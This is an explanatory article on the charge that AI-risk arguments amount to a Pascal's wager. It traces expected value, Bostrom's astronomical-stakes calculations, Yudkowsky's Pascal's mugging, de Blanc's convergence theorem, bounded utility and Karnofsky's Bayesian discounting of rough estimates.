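# The objection that AI risk is a Pascal's wager over tiny probabilities

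## Expected value, Pascal's wager and the argument from astronomical stakes

Since about 2010, critics have objected that the case for worrying about artificial intelligence (AI) repeats Pascal's wager. They say it multiplies a minuscule probability of existential catastrophe by a number of lives large enough to outweigh the low probability. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. People who work on AI risk reply either that the probability is not minuscule or that minuscule probabilities of vast outcomes deserve weight anyway.

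### Expected value

The dispute depends on a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to take the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates the rule with a coin game. It costs $1 to play, heads pays $3 and tails pays nothing, so a player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind. With a fair coin, the expected value is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or 50 cents. Declining to play is worth zero, so the rule favours playing. If heads paid only $2, the expected value of playing would also be zero, and neither choice would be better under the rule.

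Few people object to maximizing expected value when the gamble is a coin toss, but the rule is harder to accept when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are huge. Saving ten lives for certain has an expected value of ten lives, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million. If the gamble could save eleven million instead, the rule favors it over the certain rescue, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. However small a probability is, a large enough stake makes up for it.

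### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, applied this kind of reasoning to religion in the unfinished notes that became his *Pensées*. He did not try to prove that God exists. He argued that believing is the better bet. The usual modern reconstruction puts the argument in a table, where f1, f2 and f3 stand for any finite values at all:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
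| --- | --- | --- |
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f1, f2 and f3 be finite payoffs. The expected value of wagering for God is (∞ × p) + f1 × (1 − p), which is infinite. The expected value of wagering against is (f2 × p) + f3 × (1 − p), which is finite. Pascal began by treating p as one half, but a probability of one in a billion would give the same result, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is infinite. Only someone who sets p at exactly zero avoids the conclusion. Writers on AI risk use "Pascalian" for arguments that resemble this one in relying on the size of the stakes when the probability is extremely small.

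One standard objection to Pascal's wager is that its table leaves out other possible gods. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way, and the philosopher Mackie extended the list to Anabaptists, Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds a God of Atheism who hides on purpose and torments anyone who believes in him anyway. If each of these gods offers an infinite reward, the wager recommends following all of them, which is impossible. Some defenders answer that probability can break the tie, so we should choose the most likely god. That seems reasonable, but it brings back the question of how likely each claim is, which the infinite reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

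The other standard complaint is that infinite utility makes every act equally good. Someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads has the same expected value as an outright believer, because half of infinity is still infinity. The philosophers Duff and Hájek extended this point to all acts. A person who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger has some small chance of ending up a believer, and that chance times infinity is also infinity. Every possible act therefore has the same expected value, and the rule of maximizing expected value can no longer recommend anything. Philosophers have proposed repairs, such as comparing the ratios of utilities, but these replace the simple rule that Pascal relied on.

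This second problem goes away if the stake is finite, however enormous. Half of 10^16 is less than 10^16, so better odds beat worse ones again. Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger makes a wildly improbable claim about a vast stake, is a finite version of the wager. The many-gods problem remains even with finite stakes. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that at odds of one in a sextillion, many rival possibilities have to be considered too. For example, human extinction might clear the way for a species of blissful and virtuous crabs. This is unlikely, but nobody knows whether it is less likely than one in a sextillion.

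### The argument from astronomical stakes

The critics mainly targeted the work of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses by being slow to colonise space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, holds about 10^13 stars. Advanced computers built around one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 simulated minds and the supercluster 10^38. Each century of delay would then lose about 10^38 lives, or 10^29 every second. For readers who doubt that software could be a person, he also counted only biological humans. With 10^10 of them around each star, the loss was still more than 10^13 lives per second.

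Bostrom used figures like these to argue for safety, though they seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything people do now will shift the date of colonisation by only years or decades, whereas extinction would rule out colonisation altogether. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million. A standard utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should therefore put safety far ahead of speed and nearly everything else.

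He allowed that the conclusion is weaker for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction means some six billion people each losing about 40 years, a disaster he considered comparable in scale to world poverty and disease. But he added that if there is even a 1% chance that people now alive will survive to enjoy the riches of a colonised supercluster, the expected benefit to them could also be astronomical. That step somewhat resembles Pascal's wager, though 1% is far larger than one in a sextillion.

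The sums that critics quote most come from a paper of 2013. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, started with a deliberately modest estimate that leaves out space travel and digital minds. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives if each lasts a century. Now suppose that some action reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point:

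- one millionth of one percentage point is 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8
- 10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

The expected value is 100 million lives, or, as the paper has it, a hundred times the value of a million lives.

His larger estimate lets in the rest of the accessible universe and minds that run on computers, and it comes to 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Bostrom gave this figure only a 1% chance of being right, and paired it with a far smaller reduction in risk, one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point:

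- 10^52 lives × 1% = 10^50 lives
- one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20
- 10^50 lives × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

The paper gives a different answer, a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives. That is 10^20 lives, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum worked this out in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. One of them wondered whether Bostrom meant the old British billion, a million million, but the figures don't match on that reading either. A 2015 Vox article by Dylan Matthews, which *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes at length, turned "a hundred billion times as much" into 100 billion *more* lives, which made the figure about a billion times smaller again.

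None of these slips changes the conclusion, which is a fair reason for suspicion. If an answer can be wrong by ten orders of magnitude without anyone needing to change their mind, the inputs have little effect on the conclusion. An error that large would change the conclusion of the smaller calculation. Dividing its 100 million lives by ten billion leaves the action worth a hundredth of one life, which is less than almost any charity could achieve. So it matters a good deal which of the two calculations a critic has in mind.

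Both sums also rest on Bostrom's assumptions that lives are usually worth living, that their value adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person would have existed anyway. His guesses about population are also open to dispute, and some may be too low. Toby Newberry observes in *How many lives does the future hold* that one billion lives per star system per century is lower than almost every estimate of what the Earth alone can support.

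Bostrom was more careful than some of the people who used his numbers. He wrote that "one might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction in existential risk outweighs any ordinary good, and he said in a note that how to treat extremely small probabilities was still an unresolved problem for theories that add up value in this way. He offered his practical advice, to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, as a rule of thumb at best.

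Neither paper is mainly about AI. The 2013 one lists machine intelligence, along with advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology, as a likely source of existential risk. The link to AI began to matter in practice when donors had to decide where to give. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (SI) in 2000, a charity that later worked on the dangers of advanced AI and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. GiveWell, founded in 2007, evaluates charities and recommends a small number of them to donors.

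In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute (SI), which people had repeatedly asked it to evaluate. He reported that one common argument for giving to SI was that, given the stakes, "even an infinitesimal chance that it is right" would be enough. He rejected that argument and added that prominent SI representatives seemed to reject it too. In a post on GiveWell's blog (2014), he put "only limited weight" on the argument of *Astronomical Waste* and held that someone who fully accepts its conclusions could still have good reason to prefer nearer, more tangible and more certain ways of doing good.

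At least some supporters kept making the infinitesimal version of the argument, the one critics attack, whatever SI's leaders thought of it. The Vox article describes a conference where people told its author that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk beats work on global poverty, because 10^52 future people depend on it. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints the passage.

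### Baseline risk and difference probability

The conference-goers were talking about the likelihood of *decreasing* the risk, which is different from the risk itself. Much of the later argument goes wrong by mixing up the two. Baseline risk, which people in the field often call p(doom), is the overall probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Difference probability is the probability that a particular person, donation or project changes whether it happens.

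Bostrom's tiny numbers, 10^-8 and 10^-20, belong to the second kind. They are reductions in risk that he assumed for the sake of the calculation, not estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. In the same paper as the 10^-20 figure, he reported that people who had studied the likelihood typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. The paper also cites an informal poll of experts on global catastrophes, which gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100, and the British government's Stern Review on climate change, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. Bostrom warned that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement, but none of them is minuscule.

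If an action lowers the probability of catastrophe by d, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth V, then the action's expected value is d × V before costs. The baseline probability matters only because it limits how large d can be. A minuscule baseline guarantees a minuscule d, but d can also be minuscule when the baseline is high. Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline is 20%, a billion-dollar research programme would lower it to 19%, and every dollar contributes equally. A donor who gives $1,000 supplies a millionth of the money and so lowers the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. Even with a 20% baseline, the donor's effect is therefore the same as the figure in Bostrom's smaller calculation.

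Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, makes the same point with a story. God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The 50% risk of hell doesn't make the stranger worth paying, because the chance that he can affect the coin is close to zero. Thornley concludes that a high p(doom) cannot by itself rebut the charge of Pascalian reasoning. But he thinks one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to avoid the charge.

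Someone can accept that the baseline risk is serious and still doubt that any proposed action would reduce it much. An early comment on the GiveWell blog took roughly this view of existential risk in general. The writer had discussed many proposals for reducing it and was not convinced that any had a non-negligible effect on survival. An effect counted as non-negligible only if it exceeded what everyday good works achieve by making the world richer and more capable, and was large enough that acting on it would not mean giving in to Pascal's mugging.

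The size of the difference also depends on who is acting. A commenter on Thornley's post observed that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually arguing about what society or the United States should do, and assume that action on that scale could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated for a government, but he thought the same assumption about one person's career choice was far too doubtful to leave unstated.

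## How Pascal's mugging was coined and what the puzzle is

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the puzzle in *Pascal's Mugging*, an October 2007 post on Overcoming Bias, the blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson then wrote. The post describes a flaw that an AI might have if its designers combined the usual formal theory of evidence with the usual theory of choice. It is not about charity or the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the puzzle with three other people in the summer of 2006, and he still had no solution when he wrote the post.

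### Short descriptions of huge numbers

The puzzle starts with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Solomonoff induction, the best-known formal version, treats each hypothesis as a computer program and assigns it a prior, which is its probability before considering the evidence at hand. The prior halves with every extra bit of program length, so a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at 2^-20, or about one in a million. Ordinary evidence can overcome a prior this low. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), gives the example of tossing a coin 20 times and writing down the results, which leaves you believing in a sequence that had a prior probability of 1 in 1,048,576.

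What counts is the length of the program, and not how long it runs or how much memory it fills. So a very short program can describe something enormous. Yudkowsky used Knuth's up-arrow notation to show how enormous:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = a tower of exponents, 3^3^3^…, containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes

Suppose that one more arrow takes eight bits to write. Going from the second line to the third then divides the prior by 256, but it raises the stake from under eight trillion to a number with far more digits than the known universe has atoms. A fourth arrow takes another eight bits and gives a number vastly larger than the one on the third line.

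In the puzzle, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. This claim is more complicated than it sounds. Our world would have to be a simulation, the universe running it would need room for computations of any finite size, and this particular stranger would have to be in touch with someone there. Each requirement adds bits to the claim's description and lowers its prior probability. But even if that probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give more or less 3↑↑↑↑3. Anyone who maximizes expected value should apparently pay.

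Most people would assume the stranger was a philosopher trying to make quick money, and walk on. Yudkowsky worried that a program has no common sense outside its code to overrule the answer that code produces. Solomonoff induction can't be computed, so he imagined an AI running a limited version of it. Such an AI would give almost no weight to the fate of the actual Earth compared with a tiny probability of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths.

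Yudkowsky did not conclude that anyone should pay the mugger. "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars", he wrote. But he lacked a principle that justified refusing, and he asked readers for one. He had considered penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of computation, which would solve the problem, but he doubted that such hypotheses are less likely. The same rule would favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less memory to compute.

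Several readers answered that the stranger might just as well do the opposite and kill the people only if he got the money. The two possibilities would then cancel, much as rival gods do in the standard objection to Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky replied that they would have to cancel exactly. The stranger's words are at least faint evidence for the threat he made and against its reverse, and even a difference in probability that is tiny by ordinary standards outweighs everything else when multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend a similar but more careful answer, which they call the "many muggers" response. They would let Pascal discount the salient offer if many other symmetric possibilities exist. Their response therefore depends on the kind of symmetry that Yudkowsky had questioned.

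Another reader asked why Yudkowsky could make up a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3 but not a probability as small as 1/3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky answered that an AI has to get its priors from some procedure and can't choose them to fit each case. Events also don't become less likely because they would be worse. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether it might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't have skipped the calculation by assuming that anything that would kill so many people must be improbable.

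### Bostrom's dialogue

Two years later, Bostrom (2009) published a version of the puzzle as a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, in the philosophy journal *Analysis*. He credited Yudkowsky with the name and left out the up-arrow notation, the simulations and the threat.

In his version, a mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Pascal in a dark alley and offers to bring him double the value of his wallet tomorrow if he hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and refuses ten times its value too. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal says one in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the value. Pascal replies that the wallet holds 10 livres, and that he thinks the mugger is far less likely to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100. Bigger promises are less believable, and as long as their probability falls fast enough, the mugger can't persuade Pascal by raising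 his offer.

So the mugger changes the question. He claims magic powers from the Seventh Dimension and asks for the probability that he has them and will deliver on any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal puts the powers at one in a quadrillion (10^-15), and the powers plus honest delivery at one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The 10 livres are worth one happy day to him. He also values happy days strictly by their number, with no upper limit and no discount for risk or delay. The rest is multiplication:

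- 10^16 happy days × 10^-16 = 1 day, which only covers the cost of the wallet
- 10^18 happy days × 10^-16 = 100 days, a surplus of 99

Pascal admits that he has doubts about infinite values. The mugger assures him that everything on offer is finite, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

If Pascal makes a mistake, it is giving one probability for promises of every size, because the mugger then only has to promise more. A more stubborn Pascal could have kept giving each promise of happy days its own probability, as he had with livres.

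Yudkowsky made the related complaint in 2013 that Bostrom's number is too small to cause the problem. He would give odds below 1 in 10^18 that a random person is a "Matrix Lord", and at those odds the deal is not worth taking. Even a googol of lives (10^100) might be too small. A prior of 10^-100 corresponds to about 332 bits of complexity, and a full description of the higher universe and its resident could well need more than that. A googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol, is large enough, because the mugger's story would have to take on the order of a googol bits to write down to offset it, and it plainly doesn't. On Yudkowsky's account, the real puzzle starts only with numbers like that, built by exponentiating at least twice.

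### De Blanc's theorem

The problem can arise without a mugger. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, had discussed it with Yudkowsky in 2006. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proved that under certain conditions an agent's expected utilities don't converge to any value.

His agent feeds a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. It has tried some inputs already, and it gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results so far. Its utility depends on the output. De Blanc then needs two conditions:

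- The probabilities must not shrink too fast. Some computable function, always positive, has to stay at or below them.
- The utilities must be unbounded in a computable way. Their absolute size has to stay at or above some computable function that itself has no ceiling.

Given both, the expected utility of any untried input is undefined.

De Blanc's proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Expected utility here is a sum over infinitely many hypotheses, each contributing its probability times its utility, and the sum can converge only if these contributions shrink towards zero. De Blanc lists all the programs and lets B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for the input in question. B is related to the busy beaver function and exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. He then builds hypotheses whose utilities grow as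 fast as B. By the first condition, 1/p, where p is a hypothesis's probability, can grow no faster than some computable function. So infinitely many of these hypotheses have a utility of at least 1/p, which makes their contributions at least 1 in absolute size, and the sum cannot converge.

It follows that an agent of this kind with a computable utility function gets well-defined expected utilities if and only if the function is bounded. An unbounded function causes a worse problem than losing five dollars, because if paying and refusing both have undefined expected utility, the rule can't compare them, and the same is true of every other untried choice. Infinite rewards cause a similar problem in Pascal's wager, but every outcome in de Blanc's proof has finite utility.

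De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on what it perceives. He considered this dependence on perception the most philosophically questionable assumption, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. The result could be avoided by dropping that assumption, having the agent consider fewer hypotheses, or giving it a utility function that no program can compute. He suggested that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function.

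The theorem is less directly relevant to people who aren't designing an AI, because it describes an idealized reasoner and no human assigns probabilities to all computable functions. But it does rule out the idea that expected value works perfectly well except when a mugger appears.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

Bounded utility means that there is a limit to how much any outcome can be worth. Suppose Bostrom's Pascal counts nothing as better than a trillion happy days. At one chance in 10 quadrillion, the best promise the mugger can make is then worth 10^12 × 10^-16 = 0.0001 of a day, or a little under nine seconds, and Pascal should pay only a thousandth of a livre for it. If the limit were 10^20 happy days, it would be too high to change the result, and Pascal should still accept the mugger's final offer.

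Utility can approach its ceiling gradually. Neel Krishnaswami, a commenter on the 2007 post, suggested replacing a non-negative utility u with u/(u + 1), which keeps rising but never reaches 1. This preserves the ranking of guaranteed outcomes but changes the ranking of gambles, sometimes drastically. A utility of 1 becomes 1/2, so a sure gain of 1 beats a 49% chance of any gain, however large, with a 51% chance of nothing. A gentler formula would have this effect only at larger stakes, but it couldn't avoid it entirely.

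The drawback of bounding value is that additional lives count for little once total value is near the ceiling. Saving the second trillion lives is worth less than saving the first, though each person saved has just as much to gain. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that if a bounded theory measures an outcome's value by summing the value in people's lives, it will sometimes recommend a gamble that is better for no one and worse for some. Bounded theories can also be too cautious. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, call theories "timid" if they pass up arbitrarily great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk.

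Yudkowsky was reluctant to bound utility. A commenter had cited the St Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a game of chance whose expected payoff is infinite, as a reason to bound it. Yudkowsky replied that casinos have finite resources, so it is enough to limit the game rather than utility. That reply works for casinos but is less help against a mugger who claims to come from a universe with as much computing power as he likes.

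Decision theorists still disagree about how to resolve the puzzle. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) reports that many of them now consider unbounded utilities irrational, while others keep them and look for ways to rank such gambles without assigning each a numerical expected value. Some philosophers would keep utilities unbounded but ignore probabilities below a cutoff. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell proposed a statistical correction that shrinks extreme estimates.

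### Hanson's penalty and the Muggle

In a comment under the 2007 post, Robin Hanson suggested assuming that a stranger's boasts about his own powers have little bearing on whether disasters with huge numbers of victims happen. He thought this more promising than other readers' proposals to treat such disasters as improbable in themselves. Yudkowsky at first read Hanson's suggestion as an arbitrary penalty on scenarios with many victims. He replied "Aha!" when another commenter restated it and he saw the reason behind it.

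If N people exist, only a handful of them can have sole control over everyone else's lives. Someone who knows only that she is one of those N people should therefore put her chance of having such control at roughly 1/N. Yudkowsky later called this a leverage penalty. The mugger gains nothing by adding arrows to increase N, because the expected number of lives at stake, N × 1/N, stays at about one.

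Commenters soon found ways around the penalty. The mugger could threaten to create a factory farm with 3↑↑↑↑↑3 pigs in it, or to kill a single giant mind whose death would matter as much as 3↑↑↑↑3 human deaths. The penalty is based on the number of people you might have been, so it protects you fully only if the same number also measures how much is at stake. Someone who cares about pigs but could not have been one is still vulnerable to the mugging.

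In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky himself objects that the penalty can make a person impossible to persuade. In his example, the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and you refuse because your prior is one in a googolplex. Even when he tears open the sky, you refuse, because overcoming that prior would take on the order of a googol bits of evidence. Your eyes send your brain perhaps a megabit a second, or about 3 × 10^15 bits in a century. Whatever you saw, it would be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced the scene, so a prior that small works just like a prior of zero.

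The penalty would also make us reject physical theories that fit the evidence. In an example from the same essay, a colleague presents simple equations that explain dark energy and match petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. If so, those of us alive today can affect a googolplex lives merely by surviving or failing to survive. The penalty makes that too improbable to believe, so you would have to tell her the equations are wrong despite the data.

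Yudkowsky then found a partial solution. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier if the mugger is honest than if he isn't. Your probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to about a billion/N, so the expected value of his offer is about a billion lives, and you pay. Your decision depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the promise, as one would want. But you pay while still almost certain that he is lying, and Yudkowsky thought the reasoning "overly clever". He would rather treat a hole in the sky as a sign that his prior had been badly wrong. He conceded that this isn't logically coherent, but defended it by saying that a finite mind can't work out everything its beliefs imply.

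The leverage penalty doesn't solve de Blanc's problem by itself either. If every possible N contributes about one life to the total, the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... grows without limit. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the older complexity penalty, and offered the combination as his best idea at the time for an AI's prior. He first labelled the problem "semi-open", then changed that to "wide-open".

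Hanson's leverage penalty has much less force at the scale of the AI debate. Yudkowsky used 10^80 centuries of life as a loose figure for the future within humanity's reach. About 10^11 people have ever lived, and he put the prior probability of being among the few who decide the fate of all the rest at around 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which someone taking in a megabit a second by looking around would receive in less than a millisecond. But experiences like ours must be about as rare as the position they point to. If our descendants run vast numbers of simulated ancestors who see the same things, our probable influence shrinks accordingly. Even so, someone who accepts the penalty can still believe that people alive today are in an unusually influential position.

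### How the term changed its meaning

Bostrom's dialogue had already reduced the number in the puzzle from 3↑↑↑↑3 to a quintillion. Other writers moved further from the original and eventually dropped the magic too. In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), Kaj Sotala wanted to solve the original problem, so he first set aside the newer usage. He complained of a "bastardized version" that covered any argument with low probabilities and huge stakes, such as one based on a low chance of thwarting unsafe AI. In December 2015, Robert Wiblin titled an Effective Altruism Forum post *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, which suggests that people were saying it fairly often.

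In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger exploits a descendant of Pascal by using research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026) applies the question to elections. *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026) still uses the term in its older sense, as a weakness in the design of AI agents, and proposes a cutoff for negligible probabilities to fix it.

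The wider usage has some justification. A donor can reasonably be reluctant to act on a chance of 10^-20, the smaller of the two risk reductions in Bostrom's 2013 paper, without knowing about up-arrows or divergent sums. But the donor objects to the size of a probability, whereas Yudkowsky objected to a formal rule that lets stakes outgrow any penalty it imposes. Even the 10^52 future lives in Bostrom's paper are far too few to cause the problem Yudkowsky described.

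Yudkowsky was more bothered that people had begun to drop the condition about probability. In *Pascal's Muggle* he wrote that they were using "Pascal's mugging" for the feeling of being mugged when someone presents a charity with very high stakes, whether or not the probability was supposed to be low. He argued that Pascal's wager goes wrong because of the low probability, and that high stakes don't by themselves make a probability low. He called the change of meaning "enough to make me regret having ever invented the term".

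## The critics' case that AI risk rests on tiny probabilities

The most careful version of the objection is a GiveWell blog post that doesn't mention AI, Holden Karnofsky's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011). It is about donors who multiply several rough guesses together and treat the product as the good their money would do. Karnofsky had met numerous people who argued that charities working against sudden human extinction must be the best ones to support, because with so much at stake "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He didn't object to maximizing expected value, but he thought these donors were calculating it badly because they left out what they already knew about how much good an action usually does.

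### Discounting rough estimates

Suppose you could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If you take the guess at face value, the expected number of lives saved is higher if you let the child drown. This calculation doesn't discount the guess for how little you know about the research.

Karnofsky's other example is choosing a restaurant. Most people would trust 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate used a formula that treated every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13, or about 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scored about 4.88.

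Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky needed another way to weigh an estimate against a prior. GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to write up the mathematics. In the model, your experience of life gives you a prior for the value of an action, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of actions then have a value between −1 and 1. Someone now claims that a particular action is worth X, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of σ. The best combined estimate is an average of 0 and X, in which each counts in proportion to 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

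adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/σ²) / (1 + 1/σ²) = X/(σ² + 1)

For a mugger's promise with an estimated value of X, Karnofsky assumed that the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. That makes σ equal to X, and the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). He compared this with the expected value of 0.0001X calculated by a donor who tries to be cautious by allowing a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless.

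| Claimed value X | Cautious donor's value, 0.0001X | Adjusted value, X/(X² + 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

At X = 10, the adjusted value is about 99 times the donor's figure. The two methods agree at about X = 100, and by X = 1,000 the donor's figure is a hundred times the adjusted value. The donor allows a 99.99% chance of being wrong, but Karnofsky thought that an extravagant claim calls for a much larger discount. The donor's mistake is to apply the same doubt to claims of every size, much as Bostrom's Pascal did when he gave a single probability for any promise the mugger might make. In Karnofsky's model, the adjusted value peaks at one half when X = 1, so a mugger who raises his promise beyond that makes it worth less.

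Better evidence can make a large claim more credible. Suppose ten independent estimates all put the value at 10, each with an error of 10. Averaging them divides the variance by ten and raises the adjusted value from 0.099 to 0.91. With a hundred estimates, it would be 5. In a follow-up post, GiveWell proposed requiring a donation to meet a minimum level of cost-effectiveness, then judging it mainly by how robust the evidence is. This is sensible advice for donors choosing between a well-studied charity and a speculative one, and it doesn't depend on the exact formula.

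### What the formula assumes

The formula discounts larger claims more heavily only if the error grows with the claim. If σ stays at 1, the adjusted value is X/2, so a claim of 10 is worth 5 and a claim of 1,000 is worth 500. The adjusted value keeps rising with X unless the error grows at least as fast as the square root of X. If the error equals the square root of X, the adjusted value is X/(X + 1), which levels off just below 1. If the error grows faster than that, the adjusted value eventually falls back towards zero.

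We should expect the error to grow in the case of existential risk, because an estimate usually multiplies a guessed probability by an enormous stake, which also multiplies any mistake in the guess. But the formula discounts accurate estimates just as severely if the claim is large enough. If someone has measured X to within 1%, the adjusted value is X/(0.0001X² + 1), which is 50 when X is 100 but only 0.01 when X is a million. A measurement that accurate shouldn't be reduced to almost nothing. The fault is in the prior, whose tails are so thin that it rules out a value of a million whatever the evidence.

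Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and founder of the charity-pledge group Giving What We Can, agreed with the basic idea in the comments. Someone who scores 150 on an IQ test should expect a lower score on the next one, because the average is 100. But he thought a bell curve was the wrong shape for a case like Pascal's mugging, and so was a log-normal curve, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the value. Even ordinary health programmes don't quite fit a log-normal curve, since some do harm and others save more money than they cost. Karnofsky replied that these curves were more reasonable approximations for existential risk than Ord supposed, and that most of his own arguments didn't depend on them.

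How much the mugger gains from a bigger promise depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose the natural logarithm of an action's value has a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is typically off by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. The adjusted value of a claim of X is then about 1.28 × √X. A claim of 10 is worth about 4, a claim of 1,000 about 41 and a claim of a million about 1,284. The discounts are steep, but a bigger promise is once again worth more. If the estimate could easily be off by a factor of a thousand, however, the claim of a million is worth only about 2, against 1.6 for an average action. Guy Srinivasan, a reader who worked through his own log-normal versions, also found it very hard to get a large adjusted value from a sufficiently uncertain measurement. Karnofsky's general lesson therefore still holds with this curve, but his result that larger claims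 are worth less does not always hold.

In 2013 *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with supporters of the Singularity Institute (SI). This long reply to Karnofsky concedes his basic point and illustrates it with a hypothetical product called a metawidget. There is a 49.99% chance that metawidgets are worth nothing, a 50% chance that they are worth 1, and a 0.01% chance that they are worth 100. The possibility that they are worth 1 contributes 0.5 to the expected value, while the possibility that they are worth 100 contributes only 0.01. An analyst who is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, then reports that the value is 100. This report is four times as likely if the value really is 100 as if it isn't, so the ratio between the two contributions shifts from 50:1 to 50:4. The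 possibility that metawidgets are worth 1 still contributes more.

That example works because 100 isn't very large next to odds of 1 in 10,000. If the spectacular outcome were worth 100,000 at the same odds, it would contribute 10 before the analyst reported and about 40 afterwards, far more than the modest outcome. For the modest outcome to contribute more, you have to assume that the probability falls at least as fast as the value rises. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* argues that Karnofsky's bell curve builds in this assumption to an absurd degree. The curve makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10^22 times less likely than the mean, and a value a hundred standard deviations away about 10^2171 times less likely.

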